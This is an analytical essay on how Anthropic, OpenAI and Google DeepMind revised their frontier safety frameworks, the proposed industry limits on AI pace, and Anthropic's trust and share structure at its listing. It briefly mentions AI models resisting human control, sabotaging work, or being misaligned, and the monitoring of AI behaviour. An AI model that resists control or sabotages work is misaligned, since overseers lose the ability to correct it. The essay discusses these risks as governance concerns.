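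A company can change its safety framework much more easily than OpenAI could change its corporate structure, because no attorney general has to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust (see the next section). Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years and explained most of the changes, so its policy history is the fullest public record of a company revising its own safety rules.

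### Promising in advance to stop

Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would not train or release anything more until certain safeguards were in place. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

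Anthropic's models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic would then have to secure the model well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it, and expert testers would have to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

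Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power), and at least every three months, to avoid passing a threshold unnoticed. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was the promise in version 1.0 that dealt most directly with commercial pressure, since a company that needs its next model to pay for its computers can't easily stop training it.

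Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made very little allowance for competitors' actions. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A footnote ruled out taking other companies' language models into account when judging whether Anthropic's own were dangerous, with the stated aim of avoiding a "race to the bottom".

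### Exceptions and postponements

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, which is close to the argument the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

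This is a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company change its safeguards according to what rival developers do. It was easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote and left it out of its list of the version's notable changes. The main text still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as did Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. This was layering, because the promise stayed in place while a new exception changed its effect.

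Other changes in version 2.0 seem to reflect lessons from experience. Anthropic's public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in the first year the company finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing. But version 2.0 also dropped financial planning for a pause from its governance commitments, replacing it with drills for pausing training and a promise to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen.

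Anthropic made some later changes just before it had to keep a promise. It had committed to defining its ASL-4 tests before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025 and began using ASL-3 safeguards in May. Also in May, version 2.2 of its framework stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct levels, and that the risk from biological weapons comes more from large numbers of people tricking a model than from an employee stealing it.

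Those reasons are plausible, and the timing doesn't disprove them, since companies often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. The problem is that Anthropic didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company that it was learning.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a case of displacement as defined earlier. The new version dropped the commitment to pause and the higher safety levels. Security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has described the move away from implied commitments to pause as its biggest change.

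Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, its safety officer, its channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures. It also added two kinds of public document. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them.

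Anthropic's early record on the Roadmap is fairly good. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had until January 2027 to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic set this goal itself and, by its own assessment, met it in October 2026.

The new competitor clauses can raise safeguards as well as lower them. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections, delaying if necessary. If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

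Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI writing in a personal capacity, point out that this reverses the default. The old policy set strict requirements and let Anthropic relax them if rivals were careless, while the new one sets weaker requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic trained a model that a foreign government would like to steal, version 2.2 would probably have required it to strengthen its security or stop, unless it publicly invoked the exception. Under version 3.0, it can continue with ASL-3 security and describe the gap in a Risk Report.

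#### Anthropic's reasons

One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the new version was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have appeared. This is a real problem but a weak argument against pausing. Under version 2.0, Anthropic was already supposed to respond to uncertainty by acting as though the model had crossed the threshold, and it says it did so. Ambiguity is a bigger problem when a company is trying to convince others that a threshold matters.

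The second, related reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would act as each threshold was reached, but they moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes RAND's highest security standard, level 5, as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise level 5, but a weaker one for dropping level 4, the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations.

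Anthropic justifies the new policy mainly by pointing to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of a forecast. The change also spared Anthropic the costs of a possible pause and much stronger security, and left other people bearing more of the risk if the forecast was wrong.

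Commercial pressure is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation, although the company presents it as a threat to its safety work, not its income. A wish to protect either one would lead to much the same document. Whether Anthropic makes promises that would bind it without slowing it down much might help distinguish these motives. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before the release of very capable models. Anthropic included neither in version 3.0, which suggests that it is reluctant to be bound for reasons beyond fear of falling behind. In April, however, it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

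Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought a promise that Anthropic would not keep was worse than an honest statement of its limits, and they valued the Risk Reports. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. But they worried that Anthropic was still assessing itself, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the disclosures.

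They were also less upset than other critics because the 2024 exception had already made the pause conditional. Anthropic had not made that very clear. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite by an Anthropic employee, acknowledges that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

### When a pause fails and a conditional promise holds

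An example with invented numbers makes Anthropic's argument easier to check. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have each nearly finished a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can pause to do the work or race ahead without it. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to Alder and then to Birch, including profit and the weight each company puts on safety.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
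|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race together. But if Alder announces an unconditional pause, Birch gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing, so Birch races and Alder gets nothing. If Alder instead promises to pause only if Birch does, Birch gets 1 by racing, because Alder races too, and 3 by pausing, if Alder keeps its promise. Birch has to trust Alder to do so, since Alder could get 4 by racing while Birch pauses.

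Alder also has to notice if Birch cheats. If Alder detects racing in time with probability *p* and otherwise keeps pausing, Birch can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*, from racing. Pausing, which gets Birch 3, is better only if *p* is more than one third. Monitoring has to be better when racing is more profitable. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, Alder would need to catch Birch more than about 78% of the time.

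A weakness of Anthropic's conditional promise to match its rivals is that it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every rival that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information. A single careless or secretive rival is enough to release it from the promise.

One company's pause can still lead another to pause if racing alone is worth less than pausing together. If customers or regulators would punish Birch for racing while Alder stopped, so that racing was worth only 2, Birch would pause too. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. Much of the disagreement over version 3.0 is about how likely a pause was to have that effect.

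The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Suppose each unsafe model has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. If both companies race, the total risk is about 4%. If Alder pauses alone, it is 2%, so the public gains even though Alder loses. The pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if Alder's absence more than doubled the risk from Birch. That could happen if Alder's safety research had also been protecting Birch's users, but Anthropic has asserted this without fully demonstrating it.

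### The threshold for automated research

Many of the promises in version 3.0 apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic defines these as models that pass a threshold for speeding up AI research, because such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company has rewritten this threshold repeatedly.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** (September 2023) | Only an early guess, placed at ASL-4 | Define it later |
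| **2.0** (October 2024) | Does the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or fits two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Have at least ASL-3 security, with more expected |
| **2.1** (March 2025) | Treats those two tests as separate thresholds | Write a case that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned models, starting at the lower threshold |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | Keeps only the test of two years' progress in one | Pursue Roadmap goals and publish Risk Reports |
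| **3.1** (April 2026) | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the progress expected without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
| **3.4** (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | As in 3.0 |

Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In the example that Anthropic added in version 3.1, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubled progress would fit two years of those gains into one, for a yearly gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Version 2.0 used an estimate of the actual pace, about 35-fold a year, which gave a doubled rate of roughly 1,000-fold. The 9-fold figure is only an example, so the smaller result in version 3.1 doesn't mean a lower threshold.

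The choice of baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matters more. Version 2.0 compared progress with a fixed period in the past, but version 3.1 compared it with what would have happened without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Version 3.4 (2026) added the record pace as another baseline.

Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year and would now have slowed to 3-fold if people did all the research, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress. The threshold would arguably be crossed under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that AI is only making up for a slowdown in this case, so the trend may well continue without accelerating. The change is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

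Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, in Version 3.0, it removed both the threshold and the requirement to make a formal safety case once a model crossed it. By then Anthropic had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and these covered some of what a safety case would have.

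METR used confidential data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the higher threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen its current models do.

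This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep raising the threshold so that its models never met it. It also fits the argument that a company will be more honest about dangerous capabilities if admitting to them doesn't force it to stop. However, investors can sue over a misleading filing, so Anthropic had another reason to be frank. The practical effect is less clear than the announcement, because the competitor clauses apply once Anthropic has built, or will "imminently" build, a highly capable model. In an assessment dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

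On 18 November critics of Anthropic released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, condemned the company for that race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The statement's organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories were safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

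The organisers are right about what Anthropic dropped. Whether that makes Anthropic less safe than other developers depends on what those developers have promised.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company would release a model only if its score was medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that remained critical.

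In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, adding a clause that lets it relax its requirements if it can confirm that another developer has produced or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, when a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold. But the requirement to be more protective than a rival weakens whenever the least careful company gets worse, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

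OpenAI's written rule about halting development is now firmer than Anthropic's. The Preparedness Framework still requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until suitable safeguards exist, but OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it needed them. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model became critical. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026, when OpenAI had already classed Astra as critical, the document was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new corporate structure.

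This was a case of drift, since the rule became inadequate as OpenAI's models advanced, without OpenAI weakening it. OpenAI promised to revise the framework only on 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain fairly objects that OpenAI was improvising rules it should already have had. Even so, an accident and a test result prompted the promise, and the changes would strengthen protection while placing some burden on OpenAI. On 18 November, more than two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety over the whole life of a model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

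Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and automated research, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. A revision in September 2025 added harmful manipulation to these areas and expanded the coverage of models that might resist human control.

In February 2025, a year before Anthropic took the same position in version 3.0, Google revised its framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google reasoned that these safeguards would do little good unless all the relevant developers used them, and noted that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Its revision drew far less criticism than Anthropic's, probably because Google had never been so closely associated with a promise to pause.

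By the end of April 2025, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did, and Anthropic was the first to do so. They may have copied one another, responded to the same competitive pressure, or reached the same conclusion independently. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and the policy did encourage others to write frameworks. Its exception for cases where rivals are careless may have spread in the same way.

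### Separate documents for the law

Governments began to build on these frameworks in 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all call for large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The companies could have submitted their existing policies, but Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May 2026.

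A harmless part of the explanation is that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and require details that would clutter a general policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the measures it considers most important.

Liability gives companies a stronger incentive to weaken their safety commitments. Under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its own Frontier Governance Framework. If it promised to have outside experts test every major model, then launched one before they had finished, it would be embarrassed if the promise were in a voluntary policy. If the promise were in the framework, OpenAI could be fined, so a careful lawyer would advise promising less.

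OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, promises less than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests, but under the legal document OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". The legal document also omits the requirement to stop developing a critical model and the role of the internal advisory group that judges whether safeguards are good enough. It applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, while the voluntary framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The Hugging Face incident began with internal use.

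The campaign concludes that this "casts serious doubt" on OpenAI's commitment to what it left out. That goes a bit far, since the Preparedness Framework remains in force and even a fully committed company might not want to risk a fine for missing an ambitious target. Comparing the two documents still helps show which promises OpenAI is willing to let a court enforce. Companies may also maintain the document with penalties attached and neglect the other one. OpenAI's yearly review of the Preparedness Framework was already overdue when it published the narrower document.

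### Agreed limits on capability

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower AI development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) contrasted this rare agreement with continuing pressure elsewhere to speed up. In October, Anthropic added a framework on the pace of AI development to its Roadmap, with a deadline of 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Sam Altman presented OpenAI employees with three proposals under discussion in the industry. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one of them would be even harder than working out how to slow down.

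Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text, to decide where a limit on AI models should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, before the later stages of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives the score as a loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the later models.

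*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a series of such limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under Pachocki's plan, no developer would pass the first limit until it could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki thinks the companies want to slow down, but that any company that slowed down alone would risk handing control to those that didn't, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (Newsroom America, 2026).

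Both companies had nevertheless slowed down a little on their own. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". On the same day as their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. InfoQ reports that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

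The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. These steps also show that a company can pause briefly on its own, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of Anthropic's February argument. They don't show that either company would accept a pause long enough to lose its lead.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He objected that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each company measures them on its own code, and that perplexity does not reflect what happens later in training. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued that if developers limited only the first stage of training, they would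 put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

Anthropic would prefer to compare several measures at once, which would be harder to game but would also give companies more to argue about when a limit was close. Pachocki chose perplexity partly because ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation, and Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds suggests the concern is serious.

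Kaplan also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays proposed any outside check. As long as each company measures itself on private code, neither OpenAI nor a rival can tell whether the other has passed an agreed limit.

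## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of up to five outsiders who choose most of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. The board approves changes to Anthropic's safety framework, so the trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to OpenAI's nonprofit board. As part of its initial public offering in November 2026, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most questions that shareholders decide.

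### The design of 2023

Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for creating the trust. A dangerous model could harm people who had never bought anything from the company and so couldn't bargain with it. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to answer to somebody who would take those people into account. It expected the trust to get involved only in rare decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to check a model for catastrophic risks or hurry to be first to market.

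Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the trust, describe its structure in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which has almost no investment value but carries the right to elect directors. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask Anthropic for information, though it can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets.

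At first the trustees could elect one of the five directors. Anthropic promised that this number would rise in steps to three, a majority, within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested structure.

The lawyers included three ways of changing the trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment first with the shareholders or second, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board. Third, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", because people rarely get such a structure right the first time. The majority required would rise as the trust gained power.

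Anthropic did not say how large a majority shareholders needed to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but whether the trust was powerless depended on the required majority and on who held the votes. Suppose founders and employees held 25% of the votes. Outside investors, with the other 75%, could overrule the trust alone if that took 70% of the votes, but not if it took 80%. Shareholders' power to overrule the trust could matter even if they never used it, since trustees who expected to be overruled might avoid decisions that shareholders would oppose.

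Trustees may also neglect their duty. Morley and colleagues write that the company can sue to enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but they mention no public official with that power. At OpenAI, two attorneys general made the company keep its nonprofit in control. At Anthropic, the company and its shareholders are best placed to sue the trustees, though the trust is supposed to balance their influence.

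### Slow appointments and a brief majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect a director from 2023, but the first one it chose, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined only in 2024. It later chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, bringing its appointees to four of the seven board seats.

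The trust could probably have had a board majority sooner. A discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier charter that gave the trust the right to a majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made its determination by then, the trust had this right by July 2025, at least nine months before using it. Investors probably didn't cause the delay, because the trustees didn't need their permission to fill a seat.

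The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The trust kept its right to a fourth director, but for more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing the largest change to its governance since 2023, the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

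The trustees themselves have changed too. Anthropic's board chose the first five:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

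By October 2026 only Shah remained. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer listed.

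Unlike Christiano, none of the four made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One possible explanation for the appointments is that a former central banker reassures investors. Stubbs joined only days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. But Anthropic's models had also come to matter far more to armies and economies since 2023, and when the trust appointed Fontaine, Anthropic cited AI's growing effect on national security as the reason. People who have managed a financial crisis may also be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they will depend more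 on others to tell them whether Anthropic's safety claims are true.

### What the listing changed

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic wanted to protect its founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The company's leaders had never had extra votes. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve extra votes for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

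Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
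| **T** | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote when shareholders decide on a merger, but it has no vote when the trust elects its directors. The trust's seats are a majority of the board's "authorized" seats, but the trust can still lose its majority in practice by leaving one of them empty.

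Outside investors lost the most influence over board elections. Anthropic created a seat for them in 2023 to give them a direct voice, and before the listing Yasmin Razavi held a seat elected by the preferred shareholders. Now the trust and the founders together can elect every director. Investors accepted these terms anyway. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026) and reported the sale of 1.127 billion of them, including some sold by existing holders, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

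Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the listing price. Giving those shares away would not reduce the founders' 50.1%. The Class F share ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

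In Mahoney and Thelen's terms this is layering, because Anthropic added a new source of power and kept the trust alongside it. Having more than one class of shares is also quite ordinary, since founders like to keep control and investors who want the shares badly enough accept it. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, and most of them had no comparable mission to protect.

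Anthropic had reason to expect pressure. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A New York Times article, published in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience.

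Special shares can protect Anthropic from shareholder votes, but shareholders can still put pressure on it through funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts published with the prospectus let Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out. Google's Class N shares carry no votes, but if a delayed model caused Anthropic to miss a target, losing funding could hurt it far more than losing a shareholder vote. Microsoft similarly had influence over OpenAI during the November 2023 leadership crisis without having a vote.

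### Who can overrule the trust

The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, if at all, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. In the prospectus, Anthropic rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected had to work through the directors they had chosen. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

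On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, but gives neither the exceptions nor the majority needed to change the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023, the failsafe protected shareholders against the trustees, and outside investors' votes counted towards it. If Mowshowitz's conclusion is correct, the founders and employees could now use it without those votes.

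The size of the majority needed to amend the trust still matters a great deal. If it were a simple majority of general votes, the founders could amend the trust alone with their 50.1%. At two-thirds they would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves, and at 85% they would need about 70%. Requiring a separate vote of employees would give the staff a veto at any of these thresholds. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years, but it is now among the published exhibits, so investors can read its terms themselves.

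Employees could be a check on the founders, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But when OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023, they sided with a chief executive against an independent board. Rijo found in the exhibits that Anthropic's employees also lose their Class E shares, and therefore their vote, if they go to work for a rival, even if they resigned in protest.

### Shielding the mission or freeing the founders

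Defenders of the new structure can point out that the trust's most likely opponents have lost their votes. Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a new model by six months because of a serious flaw, the share price falls by a third, and large funds demand a new board. The funds might get one at an ordinary company, but at Anthropic they can't remove a single director over the founders' objections, and the trust's directors are even harder for them to remove. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the founders' control may be a long transition.

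The founders' votes become a problem if the founders want to release a model and the trust's directors don't. Anthropic created the trust partly to make sure that its leaders had the right incentives, and those leaders now hold votes that could help to weaken it. They are also under most of the commercial pressure, because they have to meet the revenue targets and pay for the computers. Their share of the votes strengthens the trust in a conflict with investors but weakens it in a conflict with the founders themselves. A conflict with the founders is more worrying in practice, because they, rather than outside investors, decide every day how fast Anthropic moves.

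So far nobody outside the company has seen either conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring that benefit. If the founders defended an expensive delay against angry shareholders, that would be good evidence that their control protects the mission. It would reveal little about the trust's independence, because the founders and the trustees would be on the same side.

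Evidence that the trust is independent would have to come from a disagreement with the founders. For example, the trustees might replace a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or fill a vacancy with a critic of the company's plans. If the founders argued against the choice, lost, and left the trust's powers alone, the trust would look like a real check on them. If they asked employees to help them cut those powers, or if the trust kept leaving seats empty when important decisions were due, it would look more like insiders controlled the company and the trustees were respectable advisers.

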